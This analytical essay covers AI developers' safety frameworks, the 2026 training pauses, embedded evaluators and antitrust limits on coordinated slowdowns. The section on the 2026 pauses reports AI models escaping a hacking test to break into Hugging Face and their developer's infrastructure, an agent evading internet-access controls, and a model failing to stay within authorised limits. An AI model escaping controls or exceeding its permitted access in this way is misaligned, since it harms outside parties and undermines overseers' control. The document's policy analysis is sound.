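OpenAI had introduced a clause about rivals in April 2025. Its framework covers models with "High" capability, which significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" capability, which create new ones without precedent. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company wrote that if another developer released such a model without comparable safeguards, it could adjust its own requirements in that area. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and then meet three conditions:

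- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI must acknowledge publicly that it is making the change;
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, but the third condition prevents a downward spiral in standards. If every developer followed the same clause, only a firm more careful than its rival could relax its standards, and it would have to stay above the rival's level. Standards could fall towards those of the least careful developer but not below them. Anthropic's footnote of May 2025 set no such limit.

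A careless rival could also influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI having to use the clause or announce that it had lowered a requirement. An internal group advises OpenAI's leadership on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and one factor it always considers is the risk that other companies' models already pose.

Google DeepMind and Meta included weaker versions of the same idea in their frameworks of February 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta asked whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic outcome, so a model that could do only what a rival's model already could might not meet that test.

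### Do these clauses deter carelessness?

A threat to relax could in principle work like the grim trigger, which keeps B careful in the original prisoner's dilemma if B's discount factor is at least 0.43.

OpenAI's clause is a much weaker threat than that, because OpenAI's safeguards must stay stricter than the rival's. Suppose A partially relaxes its safeguards and this reduces careless B's profit from 13 to 11. B still earns more than the 10 it would get from mutual care, so the threat can't deter it, however patient it is. If the relaxation reduced B's profit to 8, the threat would deter B only if its discount factor were at least 0.6. The condition about overall risk weakens the threat further, since OpenAI may relax only where its extra care was making little difference.

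The conditions that make the clause safer for the public therefore also make it a poor deterrent. OpenAI wrote only that it "could" adjust its safeguards, and the clause includes no promise to restore them if the rival improves. A rival would probably see the clause as a way for OpenAI to limit its own losses. Such a limit has some value, because a firm that knows it has one may be more willing to set a high standard initially.

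The company judging its rival gains from finding that rival careless. Public acknowledgement helps because the accused rival can answer. But an outsider would struggle to settle the argument if the two companies had tested different models in different ways.

### The pauses of 2026

If these policies described everything the companies were willing to do, neither would have stopped work in 2026 while its rivals continued. Both did.

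In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had also compromised part of its own research infrastructure. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) for two weeks and had put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

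OpenAI also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, after admitting that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. The monitoring takes about 20% more computation, so a ten-week run takes about twelve weeks on the same chips. That delay is about as long as the pause, and it recurs with each such run for as long as the company keeps the safeguard.

Other interruptions followed. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in September, after an agent got round the controls on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. It became public in November that Anthropic had delayed a training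 run by at least six weeks.

| What the company did | What came before it | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI paused training, July and August** | Its models broke into Hugging Face | The incident |
| **Anthropic paused riskier training environments, August** | Its own models had broken into outside systems | The incidents, perhaps helped by OpenAI's example |
| **OpenAI paused again and shelved a model, September** | An agent evaded its controls, and a new model failed internal tests | The incident and the test results |
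| **Anthropic promised access for outside evaluators, September** | The summer's incidents and a researcher's public resignation | Public pressure, and a wish to shape common rules |
| **OpenAI promised the same** | Anthropic's promise | The rival's pledge, under the same public pressure |

Self-interest can explain most of this. In the earlier breakdown of the payoffs, a firm has its own reason to be careful once its expected losses from an accident exceed what it would save by being careless plus what it would win from its rival. A model that attacks its owner's servers as well as other companies exposes the owner to such losses. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* adds that both companies had been heading for very large stock market flotations, which gave them another reason to avoid a second scandal.

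Regulation is a weaker explanation, since the Trump administration favoured a light touch. But senators from both parties had begun to propose oversight by mid-September, and companies may have hoped that visible restraint would influence those proposals.

OpenAI's 2025 framework probably gave the company a reason to act before it released its coming model, Astra. The framework requires safeguards for a model with Critical capability during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the August changes partly to OpenAI's finding that Astra might have reached a critical threshold for hacking. But OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and in August 2026 the company was still rewriting it.

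In February 2026, some experts claimed that OpenAI had broken the framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with "high" cybersecurity risk, without the required protection against a model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that there was no evidence that this one could. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the models in the July incident had reportedly run by themselves for days, which would seem to meet that condition. No outside body could settle the dispute, so OpenAI's interpretation of its own rule stood.

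Anthropic's six-week delay is the harder case for critics of version 3.0. It came nine months after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and the policy did not require it if the American companies are as close as Amodei says. The company evidently didn't need the promise in order to stop. But without a commitment, a rival deciding in March whether to slow down could not have planned around a delay that Anthropic chose later in the year.

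### Evaluators with office badges

On 12 September 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, so that they could watch its safety practices from inside. Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same.

This is the quickest case of one developer's pledge leading a rival to match it. Anthropic claims an earlier success, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy. But the British government was urging companies to adopt such policies at the time, so the rivals may have been responding to the government.

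Access for evaluators is also easier to match than a pause. A company that grants it gives up some secrecy and staff time, but its research hardly slows. A firm that refuses access looks as if it has something to hide, but it can explain a refusal to pause as protecting its position against less careful rivals. OpenAI's quick response is therefore only weak evidence that a pledge to slow down would spread in the same way.

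The value of the promise depends on its details. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that until companies settled and published their measures, independent auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Other critics asked how independent the evaluators could be and who would write their standards. Anthropic already addresses some of these questions in its policy for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers may not have a financial stake in the company or depend on it and similar firms for all their revenue. They may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. If the embedded evaluators worked under the same rules, rivals could learn things from them that they would not learn from a private auditor's report to the board.

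By late 2026 the promise was still voluntary and unilateral, as Amodei described it. A company could satisfy the White House accord with an auditor who visits once a year and has far less access than an employee, so hiring one by the accord's deadline of 31 December would not show that either company had kept its September promise.

### Does it help if one company stops?

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would do little except change which company was ahead. Whether that is true depends mainly on where the danger comes from and how rivals respond.

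Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 23%. If one developer stops and nothing else changes, that chance falls to about 19%. But if the other four win its customers and rush to replace it, raising their risk to 6% each, the chance is about 22%. The pause then lowers the risk by only about one percentage point, and the developer that paused loses its position.

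In this example, Anthropic is right if rivals speed up by about a fifth, but wrong if they barely react. Its argument is stronger still if the danger comes from whichever company first builds a very powerful system, because if one company holds back, another will build it a little later. The argument is much weaker for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the danger came from OpenAI's own models and OpenAI could reduce it without anyone else's agreement.

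The length of the pause matters too. A leader that is three months ahead can stop for two weeks without giving up first place. Anthropic's argument applies to long or open-ended pauses, but most of the pauses in 2026 were short.

Letting each company apply the argument to itself also creates a problem. Any of the five can say that its share of the risk is small and that the others would continue without it. All five may be correct, but if they all act on this reasoning, the risk stays at 23%. Each may also believe that it is the responsible developer whose absence would make the industry less safe. Anthropic must acknowledge the total risk and get its board's approval before relying on its small share. These requirements make the reasoning visible but do not stop the company from acting on it.

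One argument for pausing alone is that it may inform others. A developer that gives up revenue over something it found in its own tests is more believable than one that publishes a warning and carries on, as in Hermalin's model of leadership. But rivals have to know why it stopped. OpenAI's July pause followed a publicly reported incident, whereas a company that delays a training run without saying why tells its rivals very little about the hazard.

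Altman's September response to Amodei took a firmer position than the one in OpenAI's framework. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He also said that AI should progress more slowly than it could, and that the gain in safety would be well worth it. If OpenAI holds to that, it has little need for a clause that lets it relax its own safety requirements when a rival is careless.

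## Could AI developers legally bind themselves to one another?

OpenAI can slow down alone without anyone's permission, but if it agreed with Anthropic and Google to slow down together, all three could face lawsuits under American antitrust law. The agreement might not even bind them, because courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that illegally restrict competition. A developer that broke the deal could argue that the contract had never been valid.

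### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output.

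A pacing agreement closely resembles a restriction on output, because competitors would be promising to develop or release less than they could. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers a coordinated pause possibly the most valuable safety measure the industry has, and also the one most likely to break antitrust law. The wording of an agreement also matters. Holland & Knight, a law firm, contrasts an agreement to slow down collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend.

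Courts sometimes decline to condemn an agreement among competitors automatically. In 1984 the Supreme Court did this with limits on televised college football, because sports leagues can't exist unless the teams agree on some rules, though it struck the limits down after weighing them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts may also avoid automatic condemnation when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. AI developers can build models without a pacing agreement, so this second argument is probably the better one for them.

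### Why safety is a weak defence

Even under the rule of reason, developers might not be able to defend a slowdown by showing that it made the public safer. The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that clients would otherwise choose the cheapest engineer and get dangerous buildings. The court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

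The court reasoned that Congress had already decided competition produces better results, including better quality, and that only Congress can make an exception for an industry. Courts can still consider safety when it makes competition work better. For example, carmakers can help buyers compare cars by agreeing on a common crash test, but if they agreed to sell fewer cars because cars are dangerous, they would have to argue that competition itself is the problem.

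Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers than to the engineers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of lawsuits before any court has reached that conclusion. The federal government can sue, and so can customers, who can recover three times their losses. If a pause made customers overpay by $400 million, the damages would be $1.2 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal government thinks of the agreement.

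### Talking is the risky part

Section 1 applies only to agreements. If A slows down because it expects B to notice and do the same, and the two haven't communicated, A has probably broken no law. The trigger strategies that sustain cooperation in repeated games are therefore legal as long as the firms never discuss them. But firms often need to talk before they can trust each other, as Cooper and Kühn's pricing experiment showed, and talking creates the legal risk.

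A public offer to cooperate can be enough to attract antitrust scrutiny. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, brought a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had described on a call with investors how a price war would end if the company's only rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. Anthropic's statement that it would slow down if others verifiably did the same has a similar form, but it is a less obvious target because Anthropic was arguing for public safety and outside verification rather than higher prices.

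The design of a pause affects the risk. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause work on similar models, and all of them resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead assessed four versions of it:

| Version | What commits the developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
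| **Voluntary pausing** | Nothing except public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Pausing agreement** | A contract among the developers | High, because it may be automatically illegal |
| **Mutual auditor** | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Lower, but one firm's failed test still stops its rivals |
| **Legal requirement** | A statute or regulation | None for obeying it |

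The second and third versions make it easier for a firm to admit to a failed test. In the running example, a firm that stops alone earns 3 while its rival earns 13, so it has a strong reason to hide a bad result. If the rival has to stop too, both earn 10. Unfortunately, requiring the rival to stop is also the feature that most resembles a cartel. Felstead makes the same point about commitments, notification, verification and penalties, which help a pause hold but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

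### What would developers limit?

Amodei's September essay was more specific than the employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about what companies might limit together. His second step, after embedded evaluators, was for frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits. Holland & Knight list the main candidates: the computation used in training, how companies structure training runs, the use of AI to improve AI, and checkpoints a model must pass before work on it continues.

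A contract would have to turn each of these into something an outsider could check. The last three columns below are illustrations and do not come from Amodei's proposal.

| What firms limit | How an outsider might check | What might count as a breach | Loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training computation** | Chip inventories, electricity use, cloud bills | A run that exceeds the agreed number of operations | Better algorithms, or splitting one run into several |
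| **Structure of training runs** | Training logs | Using a prohibited method | New methods that the text doesn't mention |
| **Use of AI to improve AI** | Records of what AI agents did | Letting agents direct research reserved for people | A person who approves everything without reading it |
| **Work beyond a capability checkpoint** | A common test run by an outside auditor | Continuing without the required safety certificates | Weak testing that misses the capability |

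A limit on computation is the easiest to measure, but it would become less restrictive as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a firm within the limit could do what would originally have required nine times as much computation.

Checkpoints are closer to what people worry about. Suppose a developer must obtain two safety certificates once its model can break into more than half of a set of test systems. A careful tester who spends weeks on the model might get it to break into 60% of them, while a hurried tester gets it to break into only 40% and concludes that no certificates are needed. If developers tested their own models, the least thorough would face the fewest restrictions, so the agreement needs a common tester.

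In June, Anthropic said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. Firms may find it hardest to agree on what ends it. If each firm can resume as soon as its own model passes a test, firms will compete to pass first. If all of them must wait for the slowest, a firm that is behind has a reason to delay.

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination in his second step would need government support, possibly including mediation or antitrust waivers. His third step, which he acknowledged would be the most difficult, would extend coordination to undemocratic governments, with inspections to verify compliance.

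### Which routes are open?

Companies can already set standards together. Courts usually judge this by the rule of reason, and one antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggests that a standard-setting organisation could deal with AI safety under current law. But companies can misuse standards. In the 1980s American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit, which competed with theirs. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the manufacturers could be liable under antitrust law. A standard can define how to test a model, but an agreed release date would still look like a restriction on output.

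The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research projects. Participants that notify the government in time pay only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose an antitrust suit. Developers could probably use the act to build tests together or study each other's models. However, Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests that Congress could extend it to pauses that respond to a specific danger, with time limits and a public review.

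A company unsure about a project can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains whether the department currently intends to challenge the project. According to Just Security, these reviews often take months, which is a problem if a danger is urgent. A favourable letter also doesn't stop customers or states from suing, although a court may find the department's reasoning persuasive.

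General guidance would reach more companies, but there is less of it than before. In December 2024 the two federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into replacing them. The Justice Department was also considering an update to its 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing information about technical threats, but says it probably doesn't settle anything about release dates or the pace of development.

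It isn't clear how much antitrust law had held the companies back. Just Security argues that legal fears deterred a joint response to foreign companies that copy American models by training on their answers. Yet Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites an April report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together on this. In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that none had yet asked. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

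### An exemption from Congress

Congress could protect some agreements by statute. In July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican from each chamber introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let companies share information about dangers such as adversaries stealing, copying or weaponising American models.

To be protected, companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action, according to a summary from the office of Senator Adam Schiff, one of the bill's sponsors. Price-fixing, market division and boycotts would remain illegal, according to the same summary. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop them, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

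This would help developers that want to warn each other about thieves, but it would do less for those that want to slow down because they can't reliably control their own models. A related proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would help the latter more because it would also cover companies that coordinate delays to reduce security risks, though only the security risks that the text defines.

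Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

### An order from the government

If a law required every developer to stop at a certain point, they wouldn't need an agreement. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy, but also the least likely in the near term.

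The law would have to require, or at least authorise, an agreement among AI developers on the pace of development. In the 1930s oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and later argued that federal officials had known about the plan and approved. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that informal approval did not protect them from antitrust liability. Meetings at the White House under the 2026 accord therefore don't make it legal for the signatories to agree on a pace.

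The Defense Production Act of 1950 protects companies from antitrust liability when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved for national defence. The attorney general must first find that a less restrictive arrangement would not work. The government used this provision to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. It might suit cooperation against cyberattacks, but using it to slow down AI research for safety would be unusual because the law is meant to increase production.

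Several bills would create a power to halt development directly:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
- A draft bill from Anthropic would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge for a halt. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the danger would have to be foreseeable, close, and large enough to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
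- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

The first two are emergency brakes and don't limit the pace of development. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has reached the thresholds in Anthropic's draft, so even a breach like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify unless it threatened to get much worse. The third would limit the pace, but it needs the approval of a divided government. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but Trump can still veto bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author was rewriting it, perhaps without her Republican partner, to add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

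### A safety agreement or a cartel?

Opponents of an exemption make two complaints. The first is that companies don't need one. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that AI firms can deliver safe products without coordinating, and that the law already allows legitimate work on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that companies have more room to coordinate than the debate over an exemption suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

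Kanter's argument is strong for accidents that a company can prevent by itself, like the one at Hugging Face. It is weaker if the danger comes from the race between developers, because sharing test results doesn't protect a firm that stops while its competitors continue.

The second complaint is that incumbents want protection from newcomers. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy compliance costs would crush new companies and help Anthropic. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many safety concerns are sincere. But he told Tom's Hardware that the large developers are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*).

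A slowdown alone would be a poor way to keep those rivals out. The same article cites an estimate by Mozilla that models anyone can download were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. If the leaders stopped for four months and nobody else did, they would lose most of that lead. Ferguson's combination would protect them better, because the leaders would agree on a comfortable pace and regulation would make everyone else follow it. How much this would burden other firms depends on the rules. Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer only if it makes very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Start-ups below those thresholds would be exempt.

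Most of the experts that the Chamber quotes opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a cover for standards that reduce competition. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog, under an agreement that they presented as cooperation on pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting to a conspiracy. An agency reviewing an AI pacing agreement would have to determine whether the work that the companies had slowed down was dangerous or merely expensive.

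### The European rule

EU competition law would raise much the same problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU specifically covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Such an agreement is void unless it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts the firms no more than necessary, and leaves some competition.

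Two European cases suggest which agreements between competitors are legal. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because buyers would save on electricity and everyone would have cleaner air. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both agreements limited what companies would make, but only the first gave customers a better product. A pacing agreement falls between them, since customers would wait longer for a model that might be safer.

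### Holding a company to its own words

The law can also bind a developer without any contract between rivals. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, so a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't use risks legal action even if its pledge was voluntary. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, this could give the White House accord some legal force.

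The process is slow and usually starts without a fine. The FTC first obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaching it.

Vague promises are hard to enforce this way. Cato asks who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust", as the accord requires, and whether a good audit would protect it from prosecution. The law also punishes only false statements. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause, is no longer deceiving anyone. Competitors can sue each other over false advertising, but a rival that had relied on the promise couldn't force the company to keep it.

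According to *Incumbent Advantage*, in the newsletter AI Central, the FTC was already investigating in September 2026 how OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers disclosed and contained incidents involving their agents. On 3 December the Justice Department told companies that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI but would prosecute misconduct. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department's memo cites the accord's call for rigorous internal controls. Prosecutors might therefore use the accord as a guide to what a responsible company does, even though nobody can enforce it.

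### Laws that make frameworks binding

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework now violates state law, which makes a previously non-binding unilateral pledge binding. New York's broadly similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

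| Rule | What it enforces | Against whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FTC Act** | Truthful public claims | Nearly any company | Usually an order first, then fines for violating it |
| **California's act** | The developer's published framework, and reports of critical incidents | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million per violation, through the state attorney general |
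| **New York's RAISE Act** | Similar duties | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations, through the state attorney general |
| **EU AI Act** | Assessment and reduction of serious risks, and reports of incidents | Developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, through the European Commission |

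Illinois will add an annual independent audit of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The audit matters because a state attorney general can't easily tell from outside whether a company followed its own procedures.

The maximum American fine of $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with revenue of $500 million, so the threat to its reputation probably matters more. Developers also still write their own frameworks, so a company that fears being fined for breaking a strict promise can make a weaker one. In California, it may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

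Federal law may replace these state rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the original FRONTIER Act would have moved the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws to the federal level. The version under discussion in November would override only state laws that are less strict.

The EU gives developers less freedom over the content. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in a process run by the Commission, sets out how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act. The safety and security chapter asks each signatory to define in advance what level of risk it will accept, and not to proceed with a model that exceeds it. Signing is voluntary: Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both must still comply with the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able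 to fine developers that don't. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the largest fine would be $600 million.
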